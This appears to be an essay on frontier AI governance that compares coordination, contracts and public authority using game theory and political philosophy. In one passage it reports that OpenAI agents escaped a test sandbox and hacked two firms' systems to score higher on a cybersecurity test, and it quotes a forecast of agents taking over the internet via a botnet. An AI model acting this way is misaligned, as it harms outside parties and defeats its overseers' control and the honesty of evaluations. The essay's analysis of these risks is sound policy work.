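# Can AI Developers Be Bound by Public Institutions, or Only Coordinated?

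## What it means to bind a developer

AI governance means deciding which rules the makers and users of artificial intelligence (AI) must follow, and who writes them. Much of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The leading American ones in late 2026 are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, mainly through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and SpaceX, whose AI business was formerly called xAI. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most of the others depend on, usually takes part in the same discussions. Chinese companies are close behind, chiefly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

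Nearly all frontier AI work now happens inside private firms. In 2014 academic institutions released most machine-learning models, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford University's AI Index, according to an article on the law and policy site Just Security. In 2021 the US government put $1.5 billion into academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in international law, suggests that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, rather than between East and West or North and South. That is a large claim, given how much of the debate is about China. But to find out what a frontier model can do, a government does need the cooperation of the firm that built it, or a law that compels the firm to cooperate.

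### What the companies want, and who shares the risk

The developers' most obvious interest is money. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its first public sale of shares laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and its founders advertised that it had no need to earn a return. Just over three years later, it adopted a "capped-profit" model to raise more money for computing power and staff.

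Market position, prestige and a lead over rivals also matter, and they reinforce one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Amodei writes that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. A reputation for caution can therefore help a developer commercially, and some safety measures may leave it no worse off overall, so the hard cases are the measures that do leave it worse off.

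AI companies say that profit is not their only motive. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would delay selling shares until it could make safety decisions with confidence. Outsiders cannot easily check such statements, but the problem of binding developers remains even if they are true. A developer that sincerely thinks its rivals are more careless, or that an authoritarian state will otherwise get there first, has a moral reason to stay ahead as well as a financial one. Here, an interest means any aim that a company has as its own, including high-minded ones.

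Part of the risk from AI development falls on people outside the companies doing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that they did it to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The damage was small. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and Amodei admits that such warnings have drawn accusations of hype. Yet Anthropic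 also told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who read that warning can decline to buy, but the owners of hacked servers had no choice about the risk they faced.

Economists call harm that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and the public seems to be aware of the one AI development creates. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

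Outsiders also have a stake in AI's gains. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. *Silicon Sovereigns* points out that many people in developing countries fear being left behind more than they fear misuse. Axios estimates that a third of American wealth depends on shares whose value is tied to AI. A rule that slows developers down therefore also hurts people who had no part in making the rule. Such a rule may still be worth making, but it matters a good deal who writes it and for whom.

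### Driving on the right and paying taxes

Drivers need little policing to keep to one side of the road, because driving on the left is dangerous once everyone else drives on the right. The law mostly just settles which side they use.

Taxes are different. Suppose each of a town's 1,000 households pays $100 a year towards roads and drains that are worth $150 to each household, so everyone comes out $50 ahead. If one household keeps its $100, the total falls by a thousandth, and that household loses only about 15 cents' worth of roads and drains. The same is true for every household, whatever the others do. But if they all keep their money, the town has no roads or drains, so it makes payment compulsory.

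Coordination is an arrangement that each party keeps only while keeping it serves its own interest, as drivers do with the side of the road. A rule is binding when it holds for a party even though that party would gain by breaking it and no one has agreed to release it. The tax is binding in this sense. Plenty of people pay it gladly, and it binds them exactly as much as it binds the resentful. Plenty of others evade it, but the evader still owes the money and somebody has the standing to collect. (If nobody ever did collect, the debt would soon exist only on paper, so enforcement matters in practice even though it is not the whole of the idea.)

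An agreement that only had to coordinate developers can come to need enforcement, even if its wording stays the same. Two developers might promise each other three months of safety testing before any release. As long as both are short of computing power and would have waited anyway, they give up nothing by keeping the promise. If one of them then trains a model that would win the market this quarter, the promise needs something to enforce it. The years in which both firms kept it are weak evidence that they will keep it now.

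Axios described the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. As with the town's taxes, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would do better if all cooperated than if all defected. But this description could be wrong. If each company would prefer to slow down once it was sure the others would too, coordination might be enough.

### Objective order, subordinate interests

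An objective institutional order is a set of offices, rules and procedures whose authority does not depend on what any one party currently wants. The town's tax, for example, rests on an office, a statute and a procedure for appeals, which stay in place when the households or the tax collector change their minds.

"Objective" here means only that an order is independent of any party's present will. Such an order can be mistaken. A court may convict an innocent person, and the verdict stands until another court overturns it. An objective order can also take sides, as a tax code does when it favours homeowners over tenants, but no homeowner can rewrite that code at will. People do change these orders, but they have to follow the procedures for doing so, and no party can suspend the rules alone when they become inconvenient.

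Subordination of interests means letting private interests operate only within limits set by an authority they do not control. Banks, for example, compete for profit while public supervisors inspect them, sometimes from desks inside the bank. Amodei cites those supervisors as a precedent for "embedded evaluators", outside specialists with employee-like access who would check a developer's safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators in September 2026. The comparison holds only partly, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas an evaluator working inside Anthropic at its invitation has no public authority. Amodei also calls for governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators, which would be closer to bank supervision.

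### Four tests

Four questions help show whether an arrangement binds developers or only coordinates them. Does it hold when keeping to it is against a developer's interests? Who can change or end it? Who decides whether it has been breached? On whose behalf do the people who made it act?

Two rival building firms might informally agree to fit sprinklers in every new block of flats, or a city's building code might require them to. Only the code binds the firms, even though the sprinklers are the same in both cases.

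| Test | Handshake between rivals | Building code |
|---|---|---|
| Does it hold when costly? | Only until one firm needs to trim its bid to win a contract | Generally yes: a block without sprinklers gets no occupancy permit |
| Who can change or end it? | Either firm, at any time, perhaps without telling the other | The city council, by a public vote |
| Who judges a breach? | Each firm, in its own case and its rival's | An inspector, with appeal to a board or a court |
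| In whose name? | The two firms | The city's residents, future tenants among them |

The last row is easy to overlook. The people who would die in a fire are the tenants, who are not parties to the handshake. If both directors decided to drop the sprinklers, neither would have wronged the other, and no one would have grounds for complaint under their deal. The handshake would have this defect even if both firms kept it for thirty years.

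Rules and agreements bind to different degrees. In a small town where everyone knows the builders, a handshake agreement may hold up fairly well. A city with one overworked inspector may have a good building code and still have flammable flats, and large builders may have helped draft the code to keep small ones out. That last failure is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is meant to regulate. A written contract with a penalty clause would fall somewhere in the middle, since a court would judge a breach but the two firms could still agree to cancel the contract.

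### The question in late 2026

For years the usual complaint was that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa, as Just Security put it while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. The companies' public position has since shifted. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 of their employees described competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone and asked the US government for help. On 12 September the heads of Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), and in November Amodei outlined legislation. The companies have signed up to less than they have endorsed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is a page of voluntary commitments. In December six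 companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Critics from opposite sides distrust developers' calls to slow down. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show they were seeking regulatory capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but asks why the industry should police itself when Amodei, who is proposing the slowdown, runs the company in the lead.

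There are five main views of what could hold developers to a rule. The mutual advantage view is that agreement is enough, because each developer has its own reason to keep an arrangement that leaves them all better off. Defenders of contract think developers can bind themselves by making promises that a court will later enforce. Others rely on trust, and hold that a developer can use its power for the benefit of other people, much as a trustee looks after a child's inheritance. Believers in institutional design look for checks, liabilities and rewards that would lead even selfish companies to serve the public. The public authority view, which has roots in Immanuel Kant and G. W. F. Hegel, is that only an authority acting in everyone's name can bind private interests.

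How far any of these views holds depends on three disputed questions: whether developers keep their promises when doing so goes against their interests, whether governments can have authority over companies whose technology and money they have come to rely on, and whether any order can bind developers in rival states. On the last question, Amodei concedes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly China, because slowing further would let projects that haven't slowed down pull ahead.

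## The view that agreement for mutual advantage is enough

On the mutual advantage view, frontier developers can restrain one another without any authority above them, as long as each is better off keeping an agreement than having none. A company would test its models carefully, or slow down, for much the same reason that a shop gives correct change, because cheating would leave it worse off. Philosophers studied this idea for centuries before AI and learned a good deal about when it holds.

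### Rowing without a promise

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume described two men rowing a boat without having promised each other anything. Each pulls his oar because the other does, and because the boat won't go where he wants if he stops. Hume called this a convention, by which he meant a shared sense of common interest that leads each person to act in a certain way on condition that the others do too. He thought that property, language and money had all developed gradually in this way, as people found out how inconvenient it was to break the rules.

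The AI industry has its own version of this view, which Amodei calls a "race to the top" and likens to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Rivals copy a responsible practice so as not to lose staff and customers to the company that started it. Embedded evaluators are a fair example. Nobody had the power to make Anthropic or OpenAI use them, but Anthropic committed to them before any rival did. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman then called them a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same.

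Amodei admits that the leading company can do the most to raise its rivals' standards, but that it also speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. Another limit is that a practice spreads this way only if someone the company needs can see it and likes it. Customers may well reward a company for a safer product, but they have less reason to reward it for deciding not to train a powerful model.

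Hume also thought that agreement for mutual advantage has limits. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if he does not do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could not, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest, and so they need a government. On numbers alone, this is encouraging for the mutual advantage view, since half a dozen frontier developers are much closer to two neighbours than to a thousand. But a developer that breaks an agreement might gain a decisive lead over the others, whereas neither neighbour could gain the whole meadow by abandoning the work.

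### The Foole and the constrained maximiser

Thomas Hobbes had already raised a difficult case for this view in *Leviathan* (1651), through a character he called the Foole. The Foole grants that it is sensible to make agreements, but asks why he should keep one when breaking it would benefit him more. This question hardly arises for Hume's rowers, but it does for two developers that have promised each other three months of safety testing, once one of them could win the market by releasing early.

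*Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) gives the most ambitious answer. The philosopher David Gauthier contrasts two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever brings it the most. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with partners it expects to keep them, even when cheating would bring it more, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximiser would. Terms are fair, roughly, if they minimise the largest relative concession that any party has to make. Gauthier argues that agents benefit from being disposed to keep such agreements, even if they don't benefit on every occasion, because other people can partly see what sort of agent they are dealing with and offer good deals only to those they trust.

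To put the argument in numbers, suppose that cheating a partner who keeps the agreement is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual cheating 1/3, and being cheated 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other when they meet and so cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a cheat for a cooperator and gets exploited.

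Everyone can count on 1/3. A constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 whenever it meets and recognises one of its own kind, which happens with probability rp. It loses 1/3 whenever a cheat takes it in, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. A straightforward maximiser gains an extra 2/3 whenever it takes in a constrained one, with probability rq. So constraint pays better when

rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3 > 2rq/3,

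which simplifies to

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

When half the population is constrained, r is one half and the right-hand side is 3, so successful recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If cooperators recognise each other 60% of the time and fall for cheats 15% of the time, the ratio is 4, and cooperators average about 0.41 against 0.38 for the cheats. If the 15% rises to 25%, the ratio drops to 2.4 and the cheats do better, by about 0.42 to 0.39. The ratio must be higher when there are fewer cooperators, exceeding 6 when a fifth of the population is constrained and 11 when a tenth is. Even where almost everyone cooperates, it must be above 2.

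Much therefore depends on how well AI developers can tell whether their rivals are keeping an agreement. Embedded evaluators would help with this, in addition to whatever they do to make a model safer. Amodei calls them the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. In Gauthier's terms, they would raise p and lower q, because a developer could learn whether a rival was really testing for three months or only saying so.

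Other philosophers have found weaknesses in the argument itself. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen accepts much of the arithmetic but points out that it describes one actor joining a population whose members simply follow rules. When two rational actors are each choosing a disposition, neither can treat the other's as fixed, and the case for constraint gets considerably weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to this second situation, since each adjusts to the other. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier never explains how an agent comes to internalise the disposition to constrain itself.

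Chiotis's objection applies even more strongly to companies than to people. A person's character changes slowly, but a company can quickly replace its chief executive, and new shareholders may want something different from the old ones. OpenAI, for example, moved early on from a non-profit to a capped-profit model. A rival that correctly judges a developer's disposition today therefore still knows rather little about what it will be next year.

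### Hobbes's sword and the next round

Hobbes concluded that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other side will perform afterwards, because ambition and greed are stronger than a promise unless people also fear some power that can punish them. Yet Hobbes's reply to the Foole does not depend on such a power. People survive only with the help of allies, and nobody who breaks agreements and defends doing so can expect allies to accept him, except by mistake, so a single gain from cheating harms him in every later dealing.

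Game theorists have made that reply precise. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two developers, each gets 3 a round if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each developer's policy is to slow down until the other races, and then to race forever. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a unit of payoff one round from now.

Keeping the pact is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. Breaking it is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good when d is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), which is 0.5. Most businesses can easily meet that condition. If the only reason to discount the future is that the contest might end, a discount factor of 0.5 means the developers expect about two rounds.

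Now suppose that racing alone would bring a decisive lead, worth 20 instead of 5. The threshold rises to (20 − 3)/(20 − 1), or 17/19, about 0.89, and the developers must expect between nine and ten rounds. Nothing has changed about their characters or the wording of the pact. (With a prize that large, two companies could in theory do better still by taking turns to win it, but a company with a decisive lead is unlikely to hand it back.)

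Developers do talk about prizes on this scale. Karpf notes that Anthropic has been advertising a total addressable market, meaning all the revenue it could conceivably compete for, of $30 trillion. The calculation also makes the pact look more stable by assuming that the cheated rival can still punish. If nobody could catch up and the winner earned 3 or more in every later round, no discount factor below 1 would give it enough reason to keep the agreement. A known final round has a similar effect. There is nothing to lose by cheating in the last round, so there is little reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Developers who think that automated AI research will settle the contest expect something like a final round.

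Hobbes considered a prize of this kind in the Foole's hardest example, a man who breaks faith to gain a kingdom and then no longer needs allies. Hobbes answered that no one can reasonably expect such an attempt to succeed, and that success would teach others to try the same thing. Neither reply is very reassuring for AI developers, because several of them can reasonably hope to win, and a large enough lead might leave the others unable to try.

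### Two models of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a single race with no later rounds. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is "enmity". At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad for a team as a disaster.

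When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ. Winning is worth more to it than a rival's win by s times e, where s is its safety level. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. Adding teams lowers s because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose safety level matters, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same.

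With enmity at 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every pair of rows in the table, the danger is greater with more teams. The model has one exception, which occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and having more teams makes a weak team less likely to win.

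More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about who is ahead. Once everyone knows, the leader sets its safety level according to its margin over the runner-up, and cuts safety nearly to zero when the two are close. Frontier developers often publicize their models' abilities, so they are probably closer to the case where everyone knows who is ahead than to the case where no one does.

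This is compatible with Gauthier's view that better information helps cooperation, because the two arguments concern different facts. Gauthier's cooperators need to know whether a partner keeps its agreements, while the teams in the race learn how capable their rivals are. An evaluator could supply the useful information without the dangerous kind by confirming that a developer had done its safety tests without revealing how capable the model was. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy about capability can make trust harder to build.

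Enmity is the easiest of these quantities to influence. With two teams, μ at 1 and no information, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero. The model leaves out reputation, punishment and any chance to make a deal, so its percentages should not be treated as forecasts. But it does show that fear of disaster is not enough to keep competitors careful, since every team ranks disaster as the worst outcome, or tied for the worst, and they still run the risk.

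*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) brings deals back into the model. Two developers race through about 100 rounds for a large prize. Working safely costs something each round and is slower; in the main example, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. A developer that wins by unsafe work may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Han and colleagues then simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

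At that speed, developers work safely of their own accord if the chance of disaster is above 7/9. Between 1/3 and 7/9, unsafe work spreads even though developers would do better if they all worked safely. Below 1/3, unsafe work earns developers more both individually and together, and Han and colleagues count it as desirable innovation.

A rule that punishes all unsafe work can backfire in the lowest range by suppressing risks worth taking. Han and colleagues therefore test pledges, in which two developers can agree before a race to work safely. If one breaks the pledge, either the other developer or an outside institution can slow it down, though the other developer also loses some speed by doing so. Developers that refuse to pledge face no penalty. In the lowest range, most developers decline to pledge and carry on innovating. In the middle range, pledging spreads and there is less unsafe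 work than under punishment alone, particularly when punishment is weak or greatly slows the developer imposing it. The successful strategy is to work safely with a partner that has pledged and unsafely with one that has not, so a developer gains no lead by refusing to pledge.

This is the best formal support for the mutual advantage view in the AI literature, and it shows voluntary commitments doing better than blanket regulation under stated conditions. But the pledges are backed by penalties. Developers who pledge and then break their word start to appear when punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat. It is also hard to say how one real company would slow another down. In the version with an outside institution, that institution has the coercive power Hobbes thought agreements need, although developers choose whether to submit to it.

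### A dilemma, or a lack of assurance?

The arithmetic so far assumes that a developer would rather race while its rivals slow down than slow down with them. Perhaps that is wrong. In an assurance game, each party prefers to cooperate provided it is confident that the others will. Only one payoff has to change:

| What a developer gets if | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| both slow down | 3 | 3 |
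| it races and its rival slows down | 5 | 2 |
| both race | 1 | 1 |
| it slows down and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, neither developer needs a penalty to keep the agreement if it believes the other is at least 50% likely to slow down, because slowing then has at least as high an expected payoff as racing. If the payoff from being left behind is −3 instead of 0, the required confidence rises to 80%. It also rises with the number of rivals. A developer that needs all four of its competitors to slow down, and judges each separately, must be about 84% sure of each one to be 50% sure that all four will, and about 95% sure of each to be 80% sure.

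Most of what developers said in 2026 fits both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. No company wants to slow down alone in either game, so the competitive pressure described in the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, is consistent with both, though Axios took it as the mark of a prisoner's dilemma. The games differ only in what a company would do once it was sure that its rivals had slowed, and no frontier developer has been in that position.

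Some of the evidence does favour assurance. Altman said that pacing was "in everyone's interest". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, and players in an assurance game lack such common knowledge. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that, according to experts, the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A company that planned to cheat would have less reason to want verification.

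Fear also gives AI developers a reason to agree to slow down. In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the chief executives called for a slowdown only days later. People who hold such beliefs should place less value on being alone in the lead, because it may end in disaster.

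The companies' actions were less reassuring. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) points out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap, in the same week that Pachocki published the warning. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals to require outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If OpenAI lacked only assurance about its rivals, it should have welcomed audits. It may have had innocent reasons to object, such as a badly drafted bill or a dislike of differing state rules, but its lobbying is a better guide to its payoffs than a speech. However, OpenAI did pause part of its frontier development on its own after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

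The signatories also want less than the headlines suggested. The July statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signatories don't want a pause, but want the option of pausing, with a third party's support, if one becomes necessary.

Developers may not all be playing the same game, either. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, writes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants no part in such a pact. In an assurance game, each party's willingness to cooperate depends on its confidence that all the others will, so four companies that sincerely prefer a joint slowdown can all end up racing because of a fifth. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made the same argument about countries, saying "We can't pause" because China won't.

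Which game applies probably depends on the measure. Embedded evaluators barely slow development, and developers behave roughly as the assurance game predicts when deciding whether to accept them; one company's example has already influenced another. The temptation to race ahead is far larger when the measure is a real slowdown near a decisive lead, so the prisoner's dilemma is the safer assumption there. These payoffs can change. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested to ABC News that the industry could define success as airlines do, as arriving on time without a crash. If customers and investors deserted any developer that had an accident, developers would gain less from racing alone, and the prisoner's dilemma could become an assurance game.

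### People outside the bargain

The people most at risk from an airline crash have bought tickets, but AI developers put people at risk who aren't their customers. Suppose a precaution would cost each of two developers $10 million, and would reduce expected losses by $4 million for each of them and by $100 million for everyone else combined. The precaution is well worth adopting, because it would prevent $108 million in expected losses for $20 million. But each developer is $6 million better off if neither adopts it. They aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither needs assurance about what the other will do. Even if they cooperated perfectly, they would agree to skip the precaution.

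Han and colleagues' results have the same gap. They judge whether unsafe work is "collectively preferred" by the welfare of the developers in the race, who lose only their own winnings in a disaster. This is why a chance of disaster as high as one third can count as low risk. If the calculation included bystanders' losses, the range in which unsafe work was desirable would shrink and might vanish. Pledges that suited both developers would then still allow a good deal of harm.

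A defender of mutual advantage can reply that Gauthier restricts the starting point for bargaining. His proviso forbids bettering oneself by making others worse off, and a developer that imposed risks on strangers would seem to violate it. But the reason to respect the proviso is that one hopes to cooperate with the people it protects. A frontier developer needs to cooperate with its investors, engineers and large customers. It has much less need to cooperate with a particular hospital whose computers its agents might disable, and no need to cooperate with people not yet born.

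Outsiders can also lose from a slowdown. An agreement among competitors to hold back a product looks like a cartel. Adam Smith, whose metaphor of the invisible hand Amodei borrows, also warned that people of the same trade seldom meet without the conversation ending in a conspiracy against the public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a suit that four consumers filed within days of the September calls. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business unlawfully agreed to slow AI down, and they rely on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the developers' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

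The consumers may well lose their case, since public statements in favour of slowing down fall short of an agreement to do it. A slowdown might also be good for them on balance, if it prevented a catastrophe. Either way, a pact between developers would give consumers no say in how much delay to accept for how much safety. They can sue only because Congress passed the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, in 1890.

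## The view that contracts can bind developers

Defenders of contracts accept that developers will sign only an agreement that suits them. But it has to suit them only when they sign. After that, a court can hold them to it, even if one of them would rather release its model early.

### What a court adds to a promise

In American law a promise becomes a contract, roughly, when the parties intend it to bind them, its terms are definite enough for a judge to apply, and each side gives something in exchange. An outsider can then decide whether one party has broken it and order that party to pay or perform. The duty belongs to the company, so it survives a change of chief executive, while Gauthier's disposition to cooperate may not.

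How well a contract binds developers depends on the remedy for breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma between two developers, one that breaks an agreement to slow down gains 2, and its rival loses 3. Courts normally make whoever breaks a contract compensate the other side for its loss, so the developer would end up 1 worse off than if it had complied. But if racing alone brought a decisive lead worth 20 instead of 5, the developer would gain 17, while its rival would still lose 3. The developer could then compensate its rival in full and still end up 14 better off.

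The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that a contractual duty is only a prediction that you will pay damages if you don't perform. If Holmes was right, a developer with enough at stake will break the contract and pay the damages. The parties can't easily prevent this by writing in much higher damages, because American courts refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the likely loss.

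A defender of contract would ask for an injunction instead, a court order forbidding the release. Judges grant injunctions when money would be a poor substitute for keeping the agreement, which seems to be the case when a developer loses a race for a decisive lead. But the rival has to discover the breach and reach a judge before the release, because a court can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

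### Signing on condition that the others sign

A developer may be willing to sign a contract but refuse to sign first. A conditional agreement deals with this by taking effect only when enough rivals have signed. Crowdfunding often works the same way, with backers paying nothing unless the project reaches its target.

Suppose four developers are considering a contract to put every new frontier model through three months of outside testing before release. Testing costs a developer $2.5 billion a year in lost sales. Each developer that tests also makes each of the four, itself included, $1 billion a year better off by preventing accidents that would hurt the whole industry. The table shows what each developer gains, in billions of dollars a year, compared with what it would have if nobody tested.

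| Developers that test | Each one that tests | Each one that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | – |

Without a contract nobody tests, because testing always costs a developer $2.5 billion and brings it only $1 billion.

If the contract takes effect only when all four developers have signed, a developer that signs first has no obligations until then and can keep releasing models as before. If one of the others never signs, it has lost only its lawyers' fees. If the others all sign, signing gains it $1.5 billion a year. Once the contract is in force, a developer that skipped its tests would gain $1.5 billion and cost the other three $1 billion each, so ordinary damages of $3 billion would be enough to deter it.

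If the fourth developer stays out, the contract never takes effect, so one company can block a plan that the other three wanted. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has this problem. It opened for signature in 1996 but needs ratification by 44 named states, and it has still not come into force.

The contract could instead take effect once three of the four developers sign. Each of the three would then gain $0.5 billion, while the fourth would gain $3 billion, twice what it would get by joining. Every developer would therefore prefer to be the one that stays out, and if two hold out, there is no contract. The signatories' gains are also fragile. If the outsider's early releases took another $1 billion in sales from each of them, each would lose $0.5 billion a year by honoring the contract.

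Han and colleagues' encouraging results on pledges don't settle this, because their model includes only two developers at a time, so no third company can profit from a pledge between the other two. With four developers, the signatories would need a way to make staying out less attractive. They could agree to test for only one month if the fourth developer refuses to sign, or persuade large customers to buy only from signatories, although an organised boycott would raise legal problems.

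A signature is also weak evidence of good intentions, since signing carries so little risk. A developer that expects one rival to refuse can get credit for signing and never test anything. Meta's chief executive reportedly does not want to join a slowdown pact, so signing a contract that required Meta's participation would carry especially little risk.

### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) also want developers to sign while the obligation is still remote, but the obligation they propose is to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits for the general good. The amount owed would depend on the developer's profits as a share of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year), with rates that rise in brackets like an income tax.

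Under a schedule like their example, a firm pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on the slice between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the slice between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world product is $100 trillion, a firm with profits of $80 billion owes nothing. At $500 billion it owes $4 billion, and at $2 trillion it owes $209 billion, or about a tenth of its profits.

Few companies have ever earned enough to reach the lowest bracket that requires payment. A developer that thought it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $2 trillion in some year would expect to pay about $209 million, and might think this a fair price for goodwill among governments, staff and the public. Because no one yet knows which developer will succeed, one that signs also gains, in a sense, a claim on what its rivals would give away. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law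 leaves directors enough discretion to sign, much as it lets them give to charity.

The clause distributes gains and does little directly for safety, although it might make a race somewhat less intense by narrowing the gap between what the winner and the losers receive. My main doubt, which is only partly legal, is that a firm that owes $209 billion has a strong incentive to move its profits into a subsidiary that never signed.

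A court could follow the money, but the clause would then be testing its strength against the richest company in history.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for this assistance would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

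A promise like this could do a lot of good if developers kept it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts back on safety because the runner-up is close behind, and a runner-up that joined the leader would remove its reason to do so.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI is hardly a contract. OpenAI made it to no one in particular, received nothing for it, and kept the right to judge which projects were safety-conscious and how close they were. Anthropic is arguably such a project, yet OpenAI still competes with it. OpenAI may sincerely believe that the condition hasn't been met, and nobody has standing to ask a court to decide whether it has.

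### Musk v. OpenAI

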